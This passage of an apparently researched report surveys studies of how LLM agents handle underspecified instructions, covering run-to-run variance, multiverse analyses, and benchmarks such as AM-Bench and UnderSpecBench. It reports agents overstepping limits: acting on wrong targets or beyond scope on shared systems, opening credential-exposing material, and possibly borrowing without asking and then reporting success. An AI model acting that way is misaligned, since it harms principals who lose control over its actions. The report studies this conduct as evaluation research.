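| Only the trigger fixed: hedge today | 6 puts, 4 futures | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Only the instrument fixed: use puts | 8 puts, 2 nothing | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Everything fixed | 9 as instructed, 1 wrong strike | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Naming the instrument narrows the spread more than naming the trigger, but each leaves something open. The comparison can mislead if the frozen situation is quiet. Suppose eight of ten runs do nothing because the market is calm, one buys puts and one shorts futures, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. When the principal fixes the trigger and every run has to hedge, the runs might split five and five over the instrument, raising the entropy to 1 bit. The clearer instruction has exposed a disagreement about the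 instrument that inactivity had hidden, but the higher entropy makes it look as if the instruction made things worse. Testing in several situations, such as a calm day, a day after a sharp fall and the morning of an interest-rate decision, makes this mistake less likely.

### The noise floor

The last row of the table still has some spread, although the instruction is fully specified. This background variation is the noise floor, and a tester has to know its size before attributing the rest of the spread to an instruction.

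Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next piece of text. Setting it to zero reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) lists rounding in the computer's arithmetic and differences between machines among the remaining causes. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports six runs of the same 1,540 questions at temperature zero. The number of correct answers ranged from 1,199 to 1,212. That difference is small, but individual answers may have changed more often than the totals suggest.

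Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how much agents' actions vary when they repeat the same question. Agents built on four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one text. Their three tools let them search for documents, read a document and submit the answer. Each model tried each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. On average, ten runs on the same question produced 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. Each question has one official answer, so vague wording can explain little of this variation.

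These counts describe paths, and several paths can lead to the same answer. Yagubyan separates the order in which an agent calls tools from the arguments it enters into them. The study gave 19 office tasks to six models, ten times each, for 1,140 runs. To compare the order of tools in two runs, it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If one agent checks the price and buys, and another checks the price, reads the news and buys, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. To compare the arguments of two calls, it divides the number of entries they share by the number of distinct entries across both.

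The order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, but the arguments were less so, at 0.69. Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Get me ready for the investor call." Similarity in tool order was 0.89 on the clear tasks and 0.79 on the vague ones, while similarity in arguments was 0.72 and 0.52. So runs varied considerably even on clear tasks, and vagueness added to the variation. Vague wording reduced the consistency of the arguments more than the choice of model did, though four tasks are few to generalize from, and all six models are now old.

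Yagubyan also concludes that variation in the arguments is harmless, because it had no significant connection with whether a run succeeded. That may hold for office tasks, where two wordings of a search usually find the same e-mail, but applying it to trading would be risky. An order's quantity, strike price and direction are all arguments, so two agents could use the same tool to trade 1,000 and 100,000 shares and still get a perfect score for calling tools in the same sequence.

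A tester can measure the noise floor by running a complete version of the instruction in the same frozen situation. In the invented case, the complete version has an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1.49 bits for "hedge if needed". Without that comparison, the tester might attribute all 1.49 bits to the wording.

Ten runs are enough to reveal a large split, but they miss rare actions. Suppose the agent shorts futures on the whole portfolio in 5% of runs. The chance that ten runs contain no such case is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When ten runs out of ten agree, the agent could still do something else about a quarter of the time without the result being very surprising. Mehta gives a general bound for the share of runs that give the most common answer. With *k* runs, the observed share lies within

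√(ln(2/δ) / 2*k*)

of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence that is 0.78 for three runs, which is useless, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. The bound covers the worst case, and the error is usually smaller. Yagubyan, whose results rest on ten runs per task and model, recommends at least 30 for future work.

The cost of repeated runs is rarely an obstacle. In the experiment by Gao and Xiao, an agent's first complete analysis of a very large set of market data cost a median of 3.17 dollars. At that price, 59 runs would cost about 187 dollars.

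### 150 analysts and one market

Gao and Xiao's experiment shows how a few open choices can lead agents to different results. They modelled it on an earlier study in which 164 teams of human researchers tested the same hypotheses on the same data and reached different results. They replaced the teams with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Every agent received about 7 billion rows of data, covering trades and quotes for the S&P 500 fund SPY from 2015 to 2024.

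The agents had to test six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market had not changed over the period. The instruction named the feature, for example "Trading Volume", and told each agent to propose a measure for it and estimate the average change per year. Each agent also had to explain its choice of measure. A principal who writes "hedge if needed" leaves a similar choice to the agent without noticing, and may get no explanation.

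For each hypothesis, Gao and Xiao looked for the choice that best explained the differences between the agents. They then recomputed the interquartile range among agents that had picked the same option. The ranges in the table are in percentage points a year.

| Feature | Range, all agents | Range among agents with the same option | Most influential choice | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
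| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted difference between buying and selling price | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | Logarithm or plain value | 88% |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59, leaving out one group of six agents | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 | Logarithm or plain value | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
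| Realised difference between buying and selling price | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 | Weighting of trades | 14% |

Volume is the clearest case. Of the 150 agents, 60 measured it as the number of shares traded and found that it fell by 4.6% a year. The others used the dollar value of the trades and found that it rose by 6.1% a year. Dollar value is the number of shares times the price, so it can rise while the number of shares falls. All 150 estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, so a principal who had run a single agent would have received a statistically significant result whose direction depended on a measure the instructions didn't specify. Once the measure was fixed, the agents' estimates agreed to within a quarter of a percentage point.

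The interquartile range of 10.69 is almost exactly the distance between the two groups, but it was this large only because each group contained more than a quarter of the agents. If only 30 of the 150 had counted shares, both quartiles would have fallen among the dollar agents, and the range would have shrunk to a fraction of a point. Yet one agent in five would still have reported a fall where the others reported a rise. A tester should look at the full list of results before trusting any single number.

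For market efficiency, no single choice explained as much of the spread. Efficiency here means that past price movements don't help predict the next one. Some agents measured this by the correlation between successive returns, others by comparing how much prices vary over short and long intervals. That choice explained 16% of the variance. Among the agents that used correlations, those that took absolute values found a median change of +1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found −0.6%. Fixing either choice left most of the spread in place. A principal in this position has to specify several choices at once, or state the purpose of the analysis so that the agents can rule out unsuitable measures.

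In the volatility row, the most influential choice explains only 21% of the variance but accounts for nearly all of the interquartile range. This is probably because a few extreme estimates dominate the variance but have little effect on the interquartile range.

A single choice may rarely explain the spread as clearly as it did for volume. In a larger project, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers under many defensible combinations of choices. Of the 306 claims that something had risen or fallen, 50 (16%) depended on one choice alone. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome. The project tested research findings rather than instructions, but its results suggest checking first whether the principal has said exactly what to measure.

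In the experiment with 150 agents, 87% of those on Sonnet measured market efficiency by correlations, while all 50 on Opus compared variation over short and long intervals. The two models' results differed significantly on all six hypotheses. Much of the total spread therefore came from differences between the models, and a tester who had used only Opus would have concluded that agents agree on how to measure efficiency. The agents also used a narrower range of methods than people did. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier study had calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of the instruction may have favoured trend lines.

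**Review did not narrow the spread.** After the first round, two other agents reviewed each report, and its author then revised it. In these revisions, 42% of the agents changed their measure and 44% moved their estimate by more than half a percentage point, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. The reviewers could criticise a choice, but they had no information about which measure the person who set the task would have preferred.

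In a third round, every agent read the five highest-rated reports. This time the agents converged, and the range shrank by 80% to 99% among those that settled on the same type of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used correlations switched to the measure in the highly rated reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agents that had discovered a better measure would be unlikely to switch in both directions. The experiment used simple prompts and one round of review, so a more careful design might do better. Still, the result is a strong reason to keep agents from reading each other's work when testing for spread.

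### Taking pieces out of a complete task

Gao and Xiao could show that agents disagreed, but not which agents had done what the principal wanted, because no one had defined what that was. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by starting with complete tasks that have known solutions and removing information until the tasks become underspecified.

A language model first marks the pieces of a task description that could be removed, such as a file name, a threshold or a date range. It scores each piece for how much damage a wrong guess would do and for how easily an agent could guess it, on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The priority of a piece is

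damage × (1 − guessability),

so a piece that is both critical and impossible to guess comes first. The model then deletes the piece, replaces it with something vague ("the file") or replaces it with a generic phrase ("an appropriate format"). Finally, agents attempt the altered task several times, and the researchers record which parts of the work each attempt completed. They call this record the end state. It sorts the altered tasks into four classes.

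| Class | What happens over repeated attempts |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeed, and the end states differ |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeds, so the agent can infer what is missing |
| New task | Every attempt fails in the same way, because the altered text is a complete request for something else |

The last class needs an extra check, since agents can also fail an incomplete task in the same way on every attempt. A second model judges whether all attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer satisfies the altered text. In the researchers' example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users, which is clear but no longer what the principal wanted. They discard such cases.

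Deleting a detail did less harm than replacing it with vague wording. In a trial with 233 candidates, Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of the tasks after deletion and 19.2% after a vague replacement. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" makes a confident wrong guess more likely, while a missing detail is easier to notice. On this evidence, "hedge if needed" may be a worse instruction than "hedge", because "if needed" sounds like a condition.

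The finished collection has 285 altered tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) and software repair (SWE-Bench Pro). The researchers tested up to five models, all from before 2026's current generation. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Averaged over the models, the results were:

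| Benchmark | Complete task | Pieces missing | Pieces missing, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

In the last column, the agents could use a tool to question a simulated user, another language model that knew the missing information and answered only questions about it. Asking helped a lot on MCP-Atlas, where Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 78% overall and from 14% to 70% on the outcome-critical tasks. On the 20 benign tasks, asking changed no model's result by more than two tasks, as one would expect if the agents could already infer what was missing.

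The gains on the other two benchmarks were mostly small, partly because some agents seldom asked questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 gained only 6.5 points even though it asked in 87% of attempts. Many of the questions were also poor. Pu and colleagues had a model classify the faults, and the most common was packing several questions into one.

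A one-line note about the user changed how often an agent asked questions. In 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The average share of the work completed rose by 25.6 points with the first note and by 16.7 with the second, so the agent asked more than twice as many questions for an improvement about one and a half times as large.

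These gains are an upper estimate of what a real principal could offer, because the simulated user was always available and always knew the answer. A principal who hasn't yet thought about futures doesn't know the answer when asked.

### When every run agrees

Someone who only counts actions may be unable to tell a benign task from a new task, because in both, all the runs end in the same place. Pu and colleagues can tell them apart because they have the original task and its solution. The owner of the portfolio has no such reference, so ten identical runs could come from either kind of task.

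Gao and Xiao repeated the first round of their experiment with 35 agents from another vendor, OpenAI's Codex, using the same instruction. Of these, 34 counted shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.69 to 1.69 percentage points a year. The instruction was no clearer, since "trading volume" could still mean shares or dollars, but the Codex agents had a stronger default. A tester who had run only the Codex agents would have seen a modest spread and looked no further, and a principal who had meant dollars would have received a trend in the wrong direction. The one Codex agent that used dollars found a rise of 5.8% a year, close to the Claude agents' 6.1%.

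When a question has a correct answer, agreement between runs is some evidence that the agent found it. In Mehta's experiment, the agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where ten runs produced at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time where they produced four or more. The difference is partly due to hard questions, which cause both errors and variation. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro, but it raised accuracy to about 88% for the other three models, while leaving 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

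This filter misses consistent errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its mistakes on questions where its runs barely differed, compared with 25% for Llama. Some of these were not real mistakes, because the automatic marking rejected a few correct answers over details such as "and" for "&", but most of those on the hard questions were. Taking a majority vote among the runs improved accuracy by no more than two points for any model, since a vote can't correct an error that most of the runs share. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise notes that, at a single step, an agent may vary among several equally good actions or consistently choose a bad one.

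Agreement between runs is even weaker evidence when the instruction is underspecified. A fact doesn't depend on who asks for it, so runs of a model that has learned a lot about the world will tend to agree on true answers. But the model couldn't have learned what this particular owner meant by "needed".

A tester can uncover a shared default by running a model from a different vendor, which is easy and would have exposed the problem with volume. This helps less when all the models have the same habit, as all 150 Claude agents had with trend lines. In that case, the list of readings drawn up before the test is more useful than further runs. Gao and Xiao found that further agents mostly rediscovered the same choices, so for their later work they had one agent write out every defensible option and another judge which were valid. Such lists can also miss options. When a second vendor's model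 repeated the exercise for ten published papers, its list for one paper left out a correction that the first model had applied throughout. It then found support for that paper's claim in 46% of the valid analyses, where the first model had found 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, because in every case they observed, a missing option made the conclusion look more secure than it was.

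If no run has taken one of the readings on the list, the tester can write that reading into the instruction, run the agent again and compare the new position with the earlier one. If ten runs of "hedge if needed" all bought puts, an eleventh run told to short futures would show the owner the alternative in dollars. The instruction can stay as it is if the owner finds both positions acceptable. If the owner rejects the puts, all ten runs made the same mistake.

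## What agents do when an instruction has a gap

An agent that finds a gap in its instructions can guess, ask the principal, or stop without doing either. Several research groups have measured how often agents do each, usually by removing information from a complete task and recording what the agent does. The agent's response depends heavily on what is missing. Agents often stop when they don't know the goal, but when they haven't been told about a limit, they usually carry on as if there were none.

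### Missing goals, context and limits

AM-Bench is the broadest of these experiments, with 48 tasks that include merging data files, scheduling a meeting and setting directory permissions. Huang and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each model attempted all seven versions of every task three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. The study included no Claude or Gemini models.

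The researchers scored each run in two ways. Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the task's restrictions. A run succeeds only if it passes both checks. The researchers scored every run against the complete version of the task, even when the agent received only part of it. Each row of the table gives percentages of 2,880 runs.

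| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

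Without a goal, most agents left the task unfinished and did nothing forbidden. Some asked sensible questions, as when GLM-5.3 inspected a directory's policy, then asked which permissions to set and what final action to take. But agents often left the task unfinished without asking a question. In 112 of the 141 closely examined runs of GLM-5.3 in Codex on tasks with no goal, the agent left the task unfinished and did nothing forbidden. It asked for information in 55 of those 112 runs and did not in the other 57.

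When the context was unclear, agents searched, using an average of 166,000 to 181,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, compared with 107,000 for the complete tasks. When the context was ambiguous, GLM-5.3 in Codex called a tool that led to irrelevant material in 75.3% of runs, up from 1.2% on the complete tasks. The extra work didn't make up for the missing information.

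Agents asked about missing goals more than twice as often as about ambiguous ones. This matters for comparing the two, because a run that stopped to wait for a reply counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers might have achieved. If *C* is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, *J* is the run's actual success, and *F* is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete task, then

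estimated success = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

On this estimate, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, overtaking success with an ambiguous goal, which rises from 25.0% to 31.6%. Agents therefore seem more likely to notice a missing goal than a vague one, which fits the LHAW result that vague replacements did more harm than deletions. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start.

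### Limits that nobody stated

When constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than when they had complete instructions, but every finished run broke at least one rule. The agents had not been told the rules and did not work them out by themselves, so the violations are not evidence of disobedience.

The success rate of zero reflects some misleading encouragement as well as missing constraints. In the complete version of a scheduling task, the request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops both warnings and encourages the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful, so an agent that opens the packet is following the text it was given. A request that merely omitted the ban might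 have produced fewer violations.

In the ambiguous version of the task, the request still forbids clearly secret material, but the tool's description presents the packet as part of the final submission. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in 46.6% of runs. A general warning helped, but agents often gave more weight to a tool that looked relevant.

When constraints were missing, agents asked so rarely that answers would have helped little. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised the success rate only from zero to 3.2%. When agents did ask, they could often have succeeded with the full information, but they asked in just 4.2% of the failures that this information could have repaired, compared with 37.0% when goals were missing.

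If an owner has never mentioned borrowing, an agent may borrow to pay for a hedge without asking first. It can then report that the hedge is in place, having followed every instruction it was given.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. Across the incomplete versions, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw.

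### Acting on the wrong object

In AM-Bench, missing information often left the agent with nothing definite to do. Agents behave differently when they know roughly what action to take but must choose its target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026) tests this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 software and server maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The paper bases each task on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

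Each task has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The wordings vary in three respects: how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels), how precisely the instruction identifies its target (four levels), and the "blast radius", meaning whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread and could not be undone (two levels). The system and the correct action stay the same throughout. The agents run each command without asking for approval, and a program compares the system before and after each run.

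A safe success is a run in which the agent performs the intended action and affects nothing else. An overstep is a run in which the agent acts on a wrong target, exceeds the necessary scope, or does both. The researchers tested three models, two of them in two harnesses. The figures are percentages of all runs.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked | Refused | Only analysed or planned |
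|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Among only the runs in which the agent acted, the share was 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract applies the higher range to all runs, but its results table shows that the lower range is correct. DeepSeek-V4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of its runs and hardly ever asked. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only finished tasks.

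The next table compares results under the clearest and the vaguest wording, or on the contained and the shared system. The last three columns are percentages of the runs in which the agent acted.

| What changed in the wording | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, clear to vague | 72.3 → 58.5 | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Target, exact to vague | 70.9 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
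| Blast radius, contained to shared | 65.5 → 64.0 | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

Vague targets lowered the success rate far more than any other kind of gap. An instruction to remove "the old one" may match several objects, and the agents picked a plausible candidate from what they found nearby. Each task has only one intended action, so a reasonable guess at another candidate counts as an error. Because this scoring partly explains the low success rate, how often agents acted at all is more informative. With the vaguest targets, they still acted in 59.5% of runs, when asking a question would have been safer.

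Agents were about as ready to act on a shared system as on a contained one, and the result was similar in all five combinations. The instructions for the two cases differed by only a few words, so a stronger warning might have had more effect.

Agents mostly asked when they could name what they didn't know. They asked in a steadily larger share of runs as the target became less certain, since an agent that sees three candidates can ask which one the user means. Vague intent had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggests that when the purpose is very vague, the agent has no concrete question to ask. "Hedge if needed" has this problem because the agent has to notice that "needed" is a decision before it can ask who should make it.

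The same model can also stop in different ways in different harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. The paper conjectures that an explicit tool for asking the user explains the difference, but didn't test this by adding or removing the tool.

A misreading affects more things when the agent acts by changing a shared setting. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on seven kinds of task that mostly involved a single object, such as one branch or file. The share was 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks. A brokerage agent would make a similar mistake if it stopped one fund from borrowing by switching off borrowing for the whole account.

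These findings apply to small or older models. The study did not test larger ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its rates are not predictions for them.

### Noticing the gap, asking and using the answer

An agent that asks for clarification can still fail if it asks about the wrong thing or ignores the reply. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured these steps separately. They took 500 real software problems, each described fully enough for an expert to solve, and had GPT-4o write shorter, less detailed versions. Agents received either the full or the shortened version. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered using only the full description and its knowledge of which files needed changes.

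The researchers tested whether agents noticed the missing detail by randomly giving each one a complete or a shortened problem and recording whether it asked anything in its first three turns. They used three prompts. In the neutral one, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, they told it asking was critical to success. The table shows two kinds of error, in percent, for those two prompts.

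| Model | Failed to ask, neutral | Asked needlessly, neutral | Failed to ask, strong | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two versions apart without asking more needless questions. Encouragement made Llama ask about almost everything and made DeepSeek-V2 ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. The effect of adding "ask if anything is unclear" to an instruction therefore depends on the model, and it is worth testing on complete instructions as well as incomplete ones. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual rates are weak evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

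In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask the user questions. Every model solved significantly more of the shortened problems than it had without the user's help, and the largest relative gain was 74%. With the user's answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the complete problems, while Llama 3.1 reached 54%. Because the agents had to ask, these gains show how much answers can help, not how well the agents would do if they could choose whether to ask.

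The Claude Sonnet models, which were among the better questioners, explored the code first and then asked about behaviour they couldn't discover there. Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per problem, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got only slightly more information. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it still searched for them, and it solved 52.4% of those problems, compared with 55.4% of the problems where it hadn't received the locations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% with the locations and 37.9% without. The agents chose when to ask for locations, so differences in problem difficulty may explain part of both results.

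Asking good questions was not enough to make an agent perform well either. Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user as Sonnet 3.5 but solved 26.8% of the problems, compared with Sonnet's 39.6%. Similarly, being allowed to ask questions did not help most of the models in FinInteract.

### What fills the gap

When an instruction leaves out a detail, an agent may guess it from its surroundings, its tool descriptions or its training. In UnderSpecBench, agents inferred a target from the objects around them, and in AM-Bench, tool descriptions made some actions look like part of the job. A principal can inspect those objects and descriptions, but what a model learned in training is harder to see. On some of the shortened problems in Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder correctly filled in missing details from what it already knew. Ambig-SWE warns that the model may have seen the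 same public problems during training, in which case it would do worse on a company's private code.

An agent can check a fact about the code, but many gaps depend on what the principal prefers. Portfolio owners, for example, differ in how much return they would give up for less volatility, and an agent that must choose without knowing the owner's preference will apply its own attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured that attitude in twelve models.

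The researchers gave each model a forced choice between two options for its annual portfolio. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), and the model had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. They repeated this over hundreds of pairs and swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for the one listed first. For the seven models with public weights, they read the model's internal scores for the two letters. For the other five, they relied mostly on repeated answers.

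They then fitted a standard formula for the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent:

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A positive β means that the model dislikes risk, and a larger β means that it demands more return in exchange for it. A second number, κ, describes how firmly the model acts on the difference in value. The odds of choosing A over B are

*P*(A) / *P*(B) = exp(κ(*V*_A − *V*_B)).

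All twelve models were averse to risk, with estimates of β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Among the commercial models, the estimates were 0.007 for GPT-4o, 0.005 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The other models were Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 14B and two versions of Llama 3.1. The study did not include any GPT-5 model or any model that reasons at length before it answers.

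Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%. The values of σ² + μ² are 125 and 1,000, so a model favours the safer portfolio if its β exceeds 5/875, or about 0.0057. According to the fitted formula, GPT-4o picks the safer portfolio about 60% of the time, while GPT-4o mini picks the riskier one about two thirds of the time. The same company makes both models, and an owner who switched to GPT-4o mini to save money would probably not expect the portfolio to become riskier.

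The formula also gives an idea of what "hedge if needed" could mean to different models. Suppose the 10 million dollar portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 30%, and that shorting futures on part of it removes both the return and the risk of that part. These figures are illustrative. The value *V* is then highest when the unhedged share is

μ / (2β(σ² + μ²)),

or 100% if the result is larger than 1. With the lowest β in the study the result is 1.34, so there is no reason to hedge. With the highest it is 0.36, which means shorting futures on about 6.4 million dollars. Nobody asked the models about hedging, and a real agent would consider much more than two numbers. Still, two agents could both judge the need correctly by their own standards and end up 6.4 million dollars apart.

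Every model rejected portfolios that were worse in both return and risk, and most ranked three portfolios without contradicting themselves. But the models' choices also depended on details that should not matter. When two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the two letters labelling them, so the order of the list could decide a close choice between different portfolios. Adding a clearly worse third option also shifted the odds between the first two.

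Buchanan and Foster also changed the default. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045, about half its original value, and measured 0.00456 on pairs the model hadn't seen. Few principals can retrain their agent's model, and the study leaves largely open whether stating a risk preference in the instruction would work as well. It also leaves open whether the default persists when a model deliberates over many steps, as agents usually do.

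### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Some evidence suggests that newer models notice more of the gaps in their instructions. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the incomplete problems in Ambig-SWE, compared with 81% for its predecessor. In the study of Indian mutual funds, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged many of the ambiguous data fields that misled older models.

But an agent's skill at fully specified tasks is a poor guide to what it does when instructions have a gap. The following table shows each model's AM-Bench results, in percent, averaged over the four harnesses.

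| Model | Success, complete tasks | Success, incomplete tasks | Estimated success if questions had been answered | Asked, incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5 | 13.6 | 18.4 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9 | 24.8 | 35.5 | 15.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9 | 23.7 | 32.4 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 19.5 | 30.1 | 18.2 |

The two GPT models performed best on complete tasks and worst on incomplete ones. Unanswered questions don't explain this, because the models rank the same in the estimate that allows for answers to their questions. Some of the other differences between models have little to do with understanding. For instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 0.3% for V4 Flash.

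Current agents also misread instructions that leave little unspecified. In October 2026, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues released MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model from scratch, in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. They tested more than 20 agents, combining eight models with four types of harness. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, an agent needed correct figures and a workbook that met nearly all of the applicable quality criteria, so the low rate partly reflects problems with layout and upkeep. But the agents' figures were correct less than 60% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or above.

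Most of the numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment. One agent had to pay salaries every two weeks but paid the full monthly amount twice a month. Another compared two profit figures although only one of them included other operating income. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the spreadsheet still produces a believable number. One of the harder tasks is to calculate a company's value on 20 July 2027. Excel's standard function for discounting future payments instead gives the value on 31 December 2026, which is 201 days too early, and the result doesn't show the discrepancy.

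The researchers had revised the instructions repeatedly to remove the ambiguities they found, and they gave every agent a written set of house standards. MBABench-2.0 therefore doesn't test underspecification, but it does show that even careful instructions need a capable agent to interpret them. Poeltl and colleagues count the profit comparison as poor judgment, and a good accountant would have known to compare like with like without being told. Better models may well learn such habits, since they are much the same in every firm. But owners differ in how they feel about futures or borrowing, so even a better model has to ask about those preferences or find them in its context.

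### When a guess is what the user wants

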